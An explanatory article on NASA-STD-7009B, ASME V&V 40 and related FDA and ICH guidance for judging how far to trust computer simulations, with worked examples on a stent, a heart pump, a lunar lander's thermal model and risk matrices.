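# Credibility standards for computational models at NASA and in medical-device regulation

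## What the credibility standards are and why they were written

NASA-STD-7009 and ASME V&V 40 are technical standards for judging how far to trust a computer simulation when making a particular decision, such as whether a rocket may fly, whether an implant is strong enough to sell, or what dose of a drug to give in the next trial. NASA wrote the first for its own engineering work, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the second for medical devices. Part of the evidence for such decisions comes from simulation because a full physical test would cost too much, take too long or put people in danger.

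People who make decisions based on a simulation usually did not build it and often cannot rerun it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States. According to *Advancing Regulatory Science With Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* (Morrison, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2018), its device reviewers do not run simulations for the applications they handle and rely on the details in the manufacturer's report. A credibility standard sets out what the modeller should test and disclose, and helps readers such as these reviewers judge whether the testing was enough.

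### The basic terms, with a stent as the example

A stent is a small mesh tube, often of metal, that doctors place in an artery to hold it open. The artery squeezes and releases it with every heartbeat, nearly 40 million times a year, and a thin strut of the mesh may eventually crack. A manufacturer might want to show by simulation that this will not happen.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a *model* broadly as a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process, including any data that go into it. For the stent, the model consists of the shape of the mesh, the equations for how the alloy stretches, its measured stiffness and an assumption about how hard the artery pushes. A *simulation* imitates the system's behaviour. Here it is the run in which the computer applies the load and calculates the strain (the relative stretch of the metal)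 in every strut.

*Verification* means checking that the software solves the intended equations correctly and with acceptable numerical error. One half of this is looking for bugs by giving the software a problem with a known answer. A strut behaves roughly like a tiny beam, and when a slender elastic beam is fixed at one end and carries a load P on the other, the loaded end deflects by PL³/3EI, where L is the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. If the software gives a clearly different figure, there is an error in the code or in how the engineer set up the problem.

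The other half concerns the error that remains when the code is sound. The computer divides the stent into small elements and solves the equations only approximately, so the engineer repeats the run with smaller elements and checks how much the answer changes. Suppose the peak strain is 0.50% in the first run, 0.58% with elements half the size, and 0.60% when they are halved again. The second change is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, the answer will approach about 0.607%, so the third run is off by less than 0.01 percentage points. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, which follows V&V 40, also lists "use error", such as entering the wrong load, among the things to check at this stage.

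*Validation* compares the model's results with measurements, so unlike the steps above, it needs a real stent or a stand-in. The manufacturer might compress a few stents in a testing machine, record force and diameter, and compare the resulting curve with the simulated one. NASA's definition of validation ties the model's accuracy to its intended uses. This matters because a model can predict the force needed to compress the stent very well and still put the peak strain in the wrong place, so good agreement on force is weak evidence about cracking.

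NASA calls the measurements in this comparison the *referent*, while ASME and the FDA call them the comparator. NASA accepts several kinds of referent, including the real system, a similar system and a more detailed simulation. The simulation is the weakest of these, because a model that matches it also reproduces its errors. The range of conditions over which the model has agreed with the referent is its *domain of validation*. If the manufacturer tested only stents 6 to 8 millimetres wide, a 12-millimetre stent lies outside that domain.

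If the engineer adjusts the alloy's stiffness until the two curves coincide, that is *calibration* and does not count as validation, because the adjustment guarantees the agreement. Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the FDA, explained in the agency's 2024 webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* that validation uses data independent of the data used to build the model.

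*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how much uncertain inputs, uncertain parameters and numerical error affect a model's result. Strut thickness varies from stent to stent, and arteries vary from patient to patient, so the engineer can run the model many times with different values and report a range. If the alloy fails at 0.8%, a peak strain of 0.6% looks safe, but much less so if the plausible range is 0.45% to 0.9%. NASA separates aleatory uncertainty, the natural variation that more measurement cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as engineers learn more. Its term is the broader "uncertainty characterization", which also includes descriptions in words.

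The FDA defines *credibility* as trust in the predictive capability of a model, based on all available evidence. NASA defines it as the quality to elicit belief or trust in the results. I think the FDA's wording is better because a confident presentation can elicit belief in a bad model.

 Under either wording, the trust attaches to one stated use of the model and does not carry over to other uses.

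These words can mislead readers from software engineering, where validation usually means checking whether a finished product does what its users need. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explained in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that NASA kept to the modellers' usage because the standard was mainly for people who build models. Their vocabulary follows the scientific method, with the model as the hypothesis, the simulation as the prediction and validation as the experiment.

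### From the Columbia accident to NASA-STD-7009

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. The accident investigation board concluded that a piece of insulating foam had breached the heat protection on the leading edge of the left wing, CBS News reported in *NASA Vows To Fix Flaws*. During the flight, engineers had assessed the foam strike with an impact model far outside its tested range, and nobody fully presented the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties to mission managers.

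The board reported in August 2003. Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, had an executive team review its findings for lessons that applied to the whole agency. The resulting report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004), called on NASA in Action 4 to write a standard for developing, documenting and operating models and simulations.

The action had six objectives. Most of them concerned how models are maintained and used, including user interfaces that refuse out-of-range inputs, documentation, training, plans for ageing tools, repeated verification and validation as operating data come in, and a procedure for users who get results that look unrealistic. In a memo of 1 September 2006, Christopher Scolese, the Chief Engineer, added a credibility rating to these objectives, calling for a standard method of assessing the credibility of simulation results presented to a decision-maker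 when human safety or mission success is at stake.

By then NASA also had evidence that the trouble went beyond one model. In July 2005, an independent task group reported on the agency's preparations for flying the shuttle again. It found that NASA had spent tens of millions of dollars on models for this purpose without a formal development plan or explicit plans for verification and validation. The models fed into one another, so their uncertainties compounded, but NASA had largely designed the models without considering these links.

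Work on the standard began in May 2005. The drafting team looked for precedents and found plenty of guidance from the Department of Defense and engineering societies, but no federal agency with a standard for models and simulations. NASA's existing rules covered software but not validation against flight data. An interim version appeared in December 2006. After an agency-wide review in 2007 and considerable revision, the Chief Engineer issued the full standard in July 2008.

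During those years, NASA chose to specify what engineers must document and report to the decision-maker, and to leave the methods to each discipline, except for the scale for rating credibility. Blattnig and colleagues pointed out that a standard for every kind of model could not prescribe methods, because checking the numerical error in an airflow calculation is a different job from checking it in a radiation analysis. The current edition keeps this approach, and in it NASA notes that a requirement to record an activity does not make the activity compulsory. A team that never validated its model can therefore meet such a requirement by recording that fact, so the standard depends on the decision-maker to read the record and act on it.

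### How device makers and the FDA came to write V&V 40

The medical standard grew out of complaints from companies, which told the FDA that they did not know how much evidence they needed to support a simulation. The agency's 2016 guidance covered what a manufacturer should report about a simulation, but not how much evidence would be adequate. Simulation was already common in some areas of review. Morrison and colleagues interviewed 36 FDA laboratory scientists, who had advised on about 500 device reviews in 2017, and 220 of these reviews (44%) contained computational modelling. That share overstates the general rate because the scientists all worked on modelling themselves. The 220 reviews were about 9% of all those on which their office advised that year.

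The FDA worked with industry on the standard that ASME published in November 2018, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018). ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* lists the leaders of the ASME subcommittee as Carl Popelar of the Southwest Research Institute, Tina Morrison of the FDA and Andrew Rau of the consulting firm Exponent. The standard was ASME's first for medical devices, according to the society's announcement the following May, *Streamlined Medical Device Development Process Will Improve Access and Affordability of Innovations* (2019).

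Its central principle is that the required credibility should rise with how much the decision depends on the model and how bad the consequences are if the decision is wrong. A manufacturer who also runs fatigue tests on real stents needs less evidence for the simulation than one who offers the simulation alone.

Five years later, in November 2023, the FDA issued its own guidance. One reason, the agency wrote in it, was that manufacturers often failed to give a clear rationale for trusting their models. The other reason was a gap in V&V 40. Pathmanathan explained that the standard implicitly assumes that a manufacturer will validate the model with new, well-controlled bench tests. This works for some questions, such as how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, which is very hard to measure in patients and much easier on a bench.

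It works less well for software like HeartFlow, which builds a model of one patient's coronary arteries from a scan and simulates the blood flow, or for a simulated clinical trial with a population of virtual patients. The natural comparison for these models is with clinical data, sometimes only at the level of the whole population. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* points out that V&V 40 also assumes a single comparator. The FDA kept the standard's risk-based approach and widened the range of evidence a manufacturer can submit.

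### The documents in force

Drug regulators have since taken up the same ideas. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, adopted *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), or M15, on 29 January 2026. The FDA's version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), issued in June, cites V&V 40 in a footnote as the source of some of its concepts. In the same year, NASA (2026) approved a new edition of the handbook that accompanies its standard, and ASME published VVUQ 40.1, a worked example of applying V&V 40 to a tibial tray, the metal plate that sits on the shinbone in an artificial knee.

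| Document | Issuer | What it covers | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B (March 2024) | NASA | All kinds of models and simulations in NASA's work, above all those behind critical decisions | Only where a programme, project, office or contract cites it |
| NASA-HDBK-7009B (February 2026) | NASA | Ways of meeting the standard, with new guidance on AI models | Guidance only |
| ASME V&V 40-2018 | ASME | Computational models of medical devices | Voluntary; the FDA recognises it |
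| ASME VVUQ 40.1-2026 | ASME | A worked example of V&V 40 | Technical report, for illustration |
| FDA device guidance (November 2023) | FDA | Physics-based and mechanistic models in device applications; excludes stand-alone machine learning | Non-binding recommendations |
| ICH M15 (January 2026) | ICH | Modelling in drug development, including machine learning | ICH recommends it to regulators for adoption; non-binding in the FDA's version |

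NASA "highly" recommends its standard for critical decisions, but the 43 requirements become binding only when a programme's directives or a contract include them. A programme may still adapt them with formal approval from NASA's Technical Authority, which provides engineering oversight independent of the programme's management. The FDA's position is formally less strict, since a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law, but in practice the manufacturer still has to persuade the same reviewers.

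These standards are relevant to people who want to check plans written by AI systems. One proposal is to test such a plan in a world model, which predicts how the world changes when an AI system acts. Someone must then decide how much to trust the prediction.

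## Stating the decision and rating what is at stake

Before anyone examines the model's quality, the assessment team writes down the question it has to answer, describes the part the model will play in the answer, and rates the stakes. That rating determines how much testing the model needs, so a mistake at this stage weakens the rest of the assessment, even if the team does the tests well.

### The question and the context of use

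The *question of interest* is the specific question, decision or concern that the team wants to settle with the model's help. In its 2024 webinar slides, the FDA gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. A stent can harm a patient by cracking, moving, causing a clot or heating up in an MRI scanner, and each needs a different simulation. The FDA's better version is "Is the device resistant to fatigue fracture under anticipated worst-case radial loading conditions?" Fatigue fracture is cracking under repeated load, and a radial load squeezes the stent towards its centre. Because this question covers one kind of failure and one kind of load, an engineer knows what to calculate and a reviewer can tell which result would count as a yes.

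The question should also be about the real world, such as whether the stent will crack. Whether the simulation predicts the strain to within 10% is a question about the model, and the prediction could be that accurate whether or not the stent cracks.

The *context of use* describes the model's role and scope in answering the question. The FDA wants it to cover the type of modelling, the key inputs and outputs, how the outputs will help answer the question, and whether bench, animal or clinical data will also be used. In the FDA's fatigue example, the manufacturer combines simulation with physical fatigue tests to estimate safety factors. A fatigue safety factor is the strain the metal can survive divided by the strain it will undergo. For the stent described earlier, whose alloy fails at 0.8% and whose simulated peak strain is 0.6%, the factor is about 1.33. If the peak strain is instead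 0.9%, the top of its plausible range, the factor falls to 0.89 and the stent cracks.

The same kind of model can have different roles, depending on the question. According to the review *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, simulation may fully replace physical tests of whether an artificial heart valve opens wide enough for blood to pass. But when the question is whether the valve will damage blood cells or cause clots, the context of use must also mention experiments.

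The NASA standard requires a record of a model's *intended use*, including the decisions it will inform, when development starts. After testing, the developers record the model's *permissible uses*. Anyone who later wants to apply the model to a particular problem describes a *proposed use* and compares it with the permissible ones. The proposed use is NASA's closest match to a context of use.

A team can get the context wrong even when its model is sound. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around a hip implant. Engineers might validate it by loading a synthetic bone in the laboratory, and then run it for real patients. If they misjudge patients' bone density or how many steps patients take in a year, the engineers can reach a wrong conclusion even though every laboratory comparison went well. V&V 40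 helps the team check whether its validation is relevant to the context it wrote down, but somebody who knows the patients has to check whether that context is right.

### NASA's matrix

The next step is to rate *model risk*, which combines *model influence* (how much the decision depends on the model) with *decision consequence* (how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong). NASA calls this combination criticality, and an appendix to its standard includes a matrix for rating it. Influence has five grades, based on what other evidence is available. In the table below, "data" means flight or test data, and "real system" means the actual hardware in its actual environment.

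| Model influence | Other evidence available | I: Negligible consequence | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | None | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Ample data from similar systems, or credible results from another model | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Ample data from similar systems, plus either limited data from the real system or credible results from another model | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
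| 2: Minor | Some data from the real system, or limited data from it plus some from similar systems and another credible model | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Ample data from the real system, or some data from it plus data from similar systems and another credible model | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

The consequence grades cover nine kinds of impact, including injury, damage to hardware, delay, cost and failure to meet the mission's success criteria. For people, grade II means first aid, III a minor injury or occupational illness, IV a severe injury, and V permanent disability or death. NASA suggests that a programme might call a cost overrun moderate above 5% of its budget, significant above 10% and catastrophic above 15%.

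A model in a red cell is a clear candidate for meeting all the requirements of the standard. For a model in a yellow cell, the programme's managers and the Technical Authority, NASA's independent engineering oversight, decide together whether it should meet them. For a model in a green cell, the decision does not require the team to follow the standard, but the team may still use it as a guide.

Suppose engineers simulate a new valve for a ground test stand, and a wrong decision could cause a minor injury, which is consequence III. They have no test data for this valve or similar ones, and no other model, so influence is 5 and the cell is red. If another group produces credible results with a different model, influence drops to 4 and the cell turns yellow. Ample test data from similar valves would lower influence to 3, but the cell would stay yellow. Lowering influence to 2, which makes the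 cell green, would require some test data from the real valve.

Without flight or test data from the real system, a model's influence is rated at least 3, however many similar systems and other models the engineers can point to. A catastrophic consequence is red in the matrix at influence 3, so a decision that could kill someone stays red until such data exist. Even with ample data and negligible influence, the decision is still rated yellow.

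The step from 5 to 4 seems too easy to me. NASA requires the other model's results to be credible, but its definitions do not require the two models to be independent. If both use the same faulty measurement of a material's strength, they will agree and both be wrong, and the cell will still go from red to yellow.

The definitions are also open to interpretation, because NASA does not define "some", "limited" or "ample". A model backed only by limited data from the real system fits none of the detailed definitions, although NASA's shorter descriptions of the grades would probably put it at 3. Programmes may adjust the grades or use another method if they record which method they used.

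NASA sets no minimum grade on any credibility factor, even for a red cell. The team has to set and record its own thresholds, and NASA says only that criticality informs them.

### How the medical schemes rate model risk

V&V 40 has the same two axes, but the organisation making the assessment decides what counts as low, medium or high. It may also count more kinds of harm. Viceconti and colleagues list a poor result for the patient, the need for another intervention, and the company's loss of revenue or reputation.

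The FDA explains decision consequence more fully than V&V 40 does. In the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan stressed that decision consequence does not depend on the model. The manufacturer considers what would happen if the answer to the question of interest, based on all the evidence, were wrong. When an attendee asked whether rating model risk means judging how robust the model is or what happens if it fails, Pathmanathan said it means the second. A carefully tested model and a crude one therefore have the same model risk if they play the same role in the same decision.

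*Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, an assessment of a heart-pump model, departs from the FDA's definition of decision consequence by defining it as the possibility that incorrect model results lead to patient harm. Under that definition, other evidence could lower the rating twice. For example, a later animal test that would catch the model's error reduces the model's influence and also makes harm from the error less likely. The FDA's definition avoids this double counting.

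The FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider both the severity and the probability of harm, as they already do under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. NASA's consequence grades describe only severity. For example, suppose that two implants could each kill the patient by fracturing. Fractures of the first are nearly always fatal, but the tissue around the second almost always holds the pieces in place. Both implants would get the highest grade based on severity alone, but the FDA's approach allows a lower grade for the second.

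ICH M15, the guideline for drug development, describes this probability as the likelihood that a wrong decision will lead to harm, and the FDA's version keeps that wording. It is not the likelihood that the decision is wrong, so a company cannot lower the rating by arguing that its model is probably right. The later testing has to establish that.

M15 has six key elements: the question of interest, the context of use, model influence, the consequence of a wrong decision, model risk and model impact. Companies rate the last four as low, medium or high and have to justify each rating. Influence is generally high when the model is the sole support for the decision. M15 has no matrix for combining influence and consequence into model risk. The risk is low if both are low and high if both are high. If they differ, whichever matters more may decide the rating, and the company explains its reasoning.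 A drug model with low influence on a decision that would have grave consequences if wrong could therefore be rated high risk, where many matrices would rate it medium.

*Model impact* measures how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. Viceconti and colleagues noted that modelling already routinely replaces some clinical studies under well-defined conditions, such as studies of how one drug changes the blood level of another. Such a model might be the only evidence for a serious decision, and so have high model risk, but still have low impact because regulators are used to it. In the European Medicines Agency's guideline on models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug, "regulatory impact" reflects the risk to the patient and the weight of the simulation in the evidence, so it is close to what M15 calls model risk.

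The FDA's draft guidance on AI models for drugs reuses the concepts of question of interest, context of use, model influence and decision consequence, according to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe).

### One pump model in two contexts of use

*Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) describes a hypothetical assessment of a small centrifugal pump for patients whose hearts need help. The question of interest is whether the pump destroys an acceptably small number of red blood cells, which burst when the flow shears them too hard. The pump runs at 2 to 6 litres a minute and 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The model calculates the flow through the pump and estimates the damage from how much shear stress the blood undergoes and for how long.

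In one context of use, the pump takes over from the heart during surgery. The engineers use the model to find the two operating conditions that are likely to be worst for the blood. They then measure cell damage on the bench at both conditions and at a third with low flow. The bench tests provide much of the evidence, because they measure the damage directly where the model predicts it will be greatest.

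In the other context, surgeons implant the same pump to support the heart. The engineers also use the model to predict blood damage at two additional extreme conditions for which they have no bench data. Goodin and Taskin rated the model's influence as high because the simulation is the only evidence at those two conditions. They also rated consequence as high because a patient whose implanted pump damages too much blood may need surgery or a new device.

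They combined the ratings on a map with three grades on each axis. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the score is influence plus consequence minus 1, which ranges from 1 to 5. The implanted pump scores 5, which they call high risk. They did not rate the surgical use, but its influence would be lower, probably low or medium. Its consequence might also be lower, since a surgical pump stays outside the body and runs for hours rather than months.

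Both ratings may change between these uses, so it helps to keep the implant and change only the evidence. Suppose the manufacturer also measures cell damage at the two remaining conditions. The question is the same and consequence stays high, but influence falls to medium or low, and the score drops from 5 to 4 or 3. More evidence from other sources reduces the testing that the model itself needs, but on this map a high consequence keeps the score at 3 or above. NASA's matrix is more lenient. With ample data from the real system, even a decision that could cause a severe injury is green, and only decisions with catastrophic consequences can never be green.

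Goodin and Taskin's other example, a model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump, does reach 3. Design engineers use it to choose a pump speed. Influence is low because animal tests and clinical trials will follow. Consequence is high because a badly chosen speed could cause clots or death. I would accept the low influence rating only while those later tests are certain to happen. NASA's definitions count evidence available at the time of the decision, which is safer. If the company later drops the animal tests because the simulation looked good, somebody has to redo the influence rating.

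At the other extreme, a manufacturer may want to rely on simulation alone for a Class III device, the FDA's highest-risk category. At the webinar, Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, said this was possible in theory but would be difficult, with influence at its maximum and consequence near its maximum. He thought blending real clinical data with simulated trials would be easier.

A team can legitimately make an assessment manageable by changing the model's context of use. Slides by the ASME subcommittee behind V&V 40 advise teams that cannot achieve their testing plan to consider redefining the context, which changes the risk and therefore the required credibility. This works only if the team adds other evidence or reduces the model's role. Rewriting the description alone is not enough, so a reviewer should check that any other evidence the team cites exists and addresses the same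 question.

### The objection to risk matrices

Many organisations use matrices to rank hazards by probability and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also argued that matrices are a poor guide to dividing up a budget, and that two users may reach opposite ratings for the same hazard.

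A risk matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has the pump map's layout, but its axes are probability and damage, each on a scale from 0 to 1 divided into thirds. Hazard A has a probability of 0.35 and damage of 0.35, so it is medium on both and scores 3. Hazard B has a probability of 0.30 and damage of 0.65, so it is low on probability, medium on damage, and scores 2. The matrix ranks A higher, although B's expected damage (0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20) is about 60% higher than A's (0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12). Cox warned that when rare hazards tend to be severe and common ones mild, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

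Credibility standards use their matrices to determine "how much" verification and validation a model needs, as the ASME slides put it. Influence is not a probability, so multiplying it by consequence does not give an expected loss that the cells could rank wrongly. The testing is meant to find out how likely the model is to be wrong, which nobody knows beforehand. If the matrix places a model one cell off, the model gets somewhat more or less testing than it should, but no hazard is dropped from a list.

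I think this answers the objection about ranking, but not all of Cox's points. Deciding how much to test also means dividing up a budget. A matrix with few grades will give unlike cases the same grade. For example, under NASA's suggested cost limits, a 16% overrun and a death both count as catastrophic. A shift of one cell can also matter a good deal at NASA, since it can move a model from red, where the case for the full standard is clear, to yellow, where it is open to negotiation.

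The reply also doesn't help with disagreement between users, because "limited" evidence and "medium" influence remain matters of judgement. The schemes deal with this by making the judgement visible. Under M15, every rating should have a written justification, and the FDA recommends that manufacturers submit their question, context of use, risk rating and testing plan for feedback before they start the tests.

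## Grading a model with NASA-STD-7009B

Once a team knows what is at stake, it has to judge the evidence behind the model. The 2024 edition of NASA's standard divides this work into two assessments. The *capability assessment* covers how the developers built and tested the model, and they complete it by the time the model is released. The *results assessment* covers one use of the model, and the analysts do it once they have results. The decision-maker receives both.

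According to NASA, people cannot measure credibility directly, but they can grade the *factors* that contribute to it. NASA chose eleven factors that it considers important, largely independent of one another and open to objective assessment.

The capability assessment has five factors. *Data pedigree* covers the origin and quality of the data used to build the model. *Verification* and *validation* have their usual meanings. *Technical review* covers who checked the work, and *process management* covers how well the developers controlled their procedures and versions.

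The results assessment has six factors. *Use assessment* compares the proposed use with the permissible uses and with earlier ones. *Input pedigree* concerns the input data for this run. *Uncertainty characterisation* concerns how well analysts know the uncertainty of the results, and *results robustness* concerns how well they know which parameters change the results. Technical review and process management appear again, this time for the analysis.

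Suppose engineers are preparing a robotic lander for the south pole of the Moon. It must spend 60 hours in shadow with only its heaters to keep it warm, and managers want to know whether the battery and the radio will still work afterwards. The battery fails below −20 °C and the radio below −40 °C. The engineers use commercial software to model how the lander loses heat. No lander of this design has flown, and a dead battery would end the mission, so the decision falls in a red cell of NASA's risk matrix.

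### What each level requires

Each factor has five levels, from 0 ("insufficient evidence") to 4 (the best grade). The four factors in this table have the most detailed conditions.

| Level | Validation | Use assessment | Uncertainty characterisation | Results robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results agree with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, or with a more detailed model that itself meets level 4. The comparison points completely span the system's range of operation. All outputs agree. | The use lies within the domain of validation and is nearly identical to earlier uses. | Analysts carry all known sources of uncertainty through to the results by a rigorous and validated method, then analyse the uncertainty of all outputs statistically. | Analysts know in numbers how sensitive the results are to most parameters (over 50%), including most or all of the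 most sensitive ones, and to many combinations. |
| 3 | Results agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, or with a more detailed model that meets level 3. The points span a significant part of the range. All important outputs agree. | The use lies within the domain of verification and differs in minor ways from earlier uses. | Analysts carry all known sources through to the results and give numerical estimates for most outputs. | The same for many parameters (20 to 50%), including many of the most sensitive ones, and for some combinations. |
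| 2 | Results agree with measurements of a representative system, or with a more detailed model that meets level 2. The points lie within the range. At least some important outputs agree. | The use lies within the model's limits and differs in moderate ways from earlier uses. | Analysts identify most sources, put numbers on them and classify them correctly. They carry them through to the results by a simplified method. | The same for a few parameters (under 20%), with few or none of the most sensitive ones among them and no combinations. |
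| 1 | The team has stated the intended use clearly, and the concept behind the model suits the problem. | The model's type, field and purpose match the use, its assumptions are acceptable, and it can produce the outputs. The use departs substantially from earlier ones, or there are none. | Analysts identify the sources of input uncertainty and describe them in words, without working out their effect on the results. | Analysts estimate the sensitivities by analogy with similar problems. |
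| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

The *domain of verification* is the range of inputs for which the engineers have shown that the software's solution is correct and accurate enough. The *limits* are wider, since they mark where the model stops working at all. The percentages for robustness are a guideline, because NASA thought that no single definition of "few", "many" and "most" would suit every case.

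The other seven factors need only four columns because three pairs of them have nearly the same levels: data pedigree and input pedigree, the two technical review factors, and the two process management factors.

| Level | Data pedigree, input pedigree | Verification | Technical review (both) | Process management (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The team can trace all data to the real system, and all are accurate enough. | Reliable practices cover the whole model, and all numerical errors meet the project's requirements. | Favourable independent review of all other factors in the assessment. The reviewers also grade the evidence themselves and reproduce the outcomes. | The team uses measurements, including feedback from users, to improve the model and the process. |
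| 3 | The team can trace all data to a sufficiently representative referent, and all significant data are accurate enough. | Rigorous practices cover the whole model, and all important errors meet the requirements. | Favourable independent review of all other factors in the assessment. | The team controls a formal process strictly, and measures and documents compliance. |
| 2 | The team can trace most data to formal documents and has at least estimated the uncertainty of all data. | Documented practices cover all features, and most important errors meet the requirements. | Favourable formal review inside the organisation, covering at least the three main technical factors. | Formal, approved documents set out roles, process and requirements. |
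| 1 | The team can trace some data to informal documents and knows the source of all significant data. | Informal checks, with some evidence of success. | Favourable informal review inside the organisation, with the same minimum scope. | The same, but informal. |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

A team reaches a level only if it meets every condition in the definition, so one unmet condition can lower a score sharply. In the 2008 paper *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues applied an earlier scale with the same rule to a statistical analysis of hurricane records going back to 1851. The researcher thought that nearly all of the validation deserved a 4, the top level. But the study had assumed that the recorded storm tracks and wind speeds contained no errors, so validation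 got a 1, the lowest level on that scale.

NASA's scale requires *conceptual validation* (level 1) before any higher grade for validation. The team must show that the ideas in the model suit the problem before comparing numbers. For example, the lander will lose heat through its legs into the frozen ground. A model without the legs might agree well with a test in which the lander hangs from cables, but it would still be wrong on the Moon.

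NASA also tells teams not to combine the grades or compare them across factors. A 3 for verification and a 3 for validation rest on different kinds of evidence, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. The numbers only show the order of the levels, and a programme may replace them with other labels.

Some of the wording leaves room for dispute. For verification, "rigorous" practices earn a 3 and "reliable" ones a 4, but NASA defines neither word. The 2016 edition used "formal" at level 3, which was easier to check. A clearer difference is that all errors must meet the requirements at level 4, but only the important ones must at level 3. Teams should also grade from the full definitions rather than NASA's summary table, which has "some" data at level 2 of the pedigree factors where the full definition has "most". An appendix to NASA's 2026 handbook goes through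 the eleven factors one at a time.

### Grading the lander model as built

The engineers measured the heat leak through sample insulation blankets from the same batch as the lander's, and they can trace every other number to a test report. The samples are representative and the significant data are accurate enough, so the model scores a 3 for data pedigree. A 4 would require data from the lander itself.

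For verification, NASA expects teams that use commercial software to check both the software and the model they build with it, and warns that teams sometimes neglect the software. The engineers obtain the vendor's test results, solve problems with known answers and refine the model's grid. The project allows a numerical error of up to 0.5 °C. The errors in the battery and radio temperatures are within this limit, but the error in the antenna mast temperature is 0.8 °C. The mast is not important here, so the model scores 3 for verification.

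Next, the engineers put the finished lander in a vacuum chamber with very cold walls and run five tests lasting 12 to 48 hours each. The project has to define in advance what counts as agreement, and at a minimum, the uncertainty ranges of the prediction and the measurement must overlap.

| Temperature after 48 hours | Predicted | Measured | Ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | −8 ± 3 °C | −10 ± 1 °C | Yes |
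| Radio | −21 ± 2 °C | −30 ± 1 °C | No |

A test of the real lander in a representative environment could support level 3 for validation. But level 3 requires all the important outputs to agree with the test. The radio is one of those outputs and does not agree, so validation is level 2.

The overlap rule is weak by itself, because a prediction with a wider uncertainty range passes more easily. If the engineers had given the radio's temperature as −21 ± 10 °C, the ranges would have overlapped, although the prediction would have been just as far off. A project should therefore also limit the difference between prediction and measurement, for example to 4 °C.

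Even if the radio had agreed perfectly with the model, validation could not have risen above level 3. Level 4 requires measurements of the real system in its operating environment, and no lander of this design has been on the Moon. NASA does allow a comparison with a more detailed model, but that model must also meet level 4, so somebody still needs measurements from a mission. Ground equipment can meet this requirement because engineers can measure, for example, a test-stand valve where it operates.

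This ceiling is normal for the most serious decisions. Blattnig and colleagues assumed that such decisions come before any measurements of the real system in its real environment, since the simulation would otherwise be unnecessary. No team can therefore meet a programme's requirement of a 4 for validation before a first flight.

The technical review factor depends on NASA's definition of *peer review*, which is an assessment by one or more people whose technical standing equals that of the people responsible for the work. A review is formal if the programme authorises it and the reviewers follow explicit rules set by the reviewed or the reviewing organisation. Its independence depends on how far removed the reviewers are from the organisation that develops or uses the model. NASA does not require reviews, but if they take place, the team must record the results and report the findings to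 the decision-maker.

A panel from another NASA centre reviews the lander model's data, verification, validation and process management. It judges the work sound, provided the engineers report the failed radio comparison. The review earns a 3. For a 4, the panel would also have to grade the evidence and reproduce outcomes such as the chamber comparison.

Every level from 1 up requires a favourable review. Read literally, this rule leaves the factor at 0 when a thorough review finds the model unfit, the same level it would have with no review. The decision-maker cannot tell from the grade alone which of the two happened, so the separate report of the findings matters.

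Process management includes *configuration management*, which means tracking versions and changes so that everyone knows which version produced which result. The lander team gets a 3 because it has an approved process, follows it strictly and measures its compliance. It could reach a 4 by using those measurements to improve the process.

### Grading the lander's results

Before running the model for the real mission, the analysts compare this proposed use with the permissible uses that the developers recorded. NASA lists what to compare: the type and purpose of the use, what the model includes and assumes, the range of parameter values, and the accuracy of the outputs. The lander model leaves out the heat that remains in the engine after landing. The analysts accept this omission because the extra heat would only keep the lander warmer, and they accept the model for the mission.

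The use assessment is nevertheless only 1, because this is the model's first use and level 2 requires at most moderate differences from earlier uses. More testing would not raise the score. NASA reasons that analysts learn from earlier uses how to set up the model, and decision-makers see how well its results have served in similar decisions. The standard does not define an earlier use, so a team might argue that its own design studies count. An assessor should ask whether anyone later found out if the predictions from those studies were right.

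If a second lander of the same design went to a similar site, the use assessment grade could rise to 3 or 4. A 3 requires only that the use lie within the domain of verification, where the numerical solution is sound, so the model may still be extrapolating beyond the conditions in which it has been compared with measurements.

The mission's inputs include the ground temperature at the landing site, the lander's tilt and the heat the battery gives off. The analysts can trace all of them and have estimated their uncertainties. But the ground temperature, a significant input, comes from an orbiting instrument that averages over a wide area, and its uncertainty is larger than the project accepts. That alone lowers input pedigree from 3 to 2.

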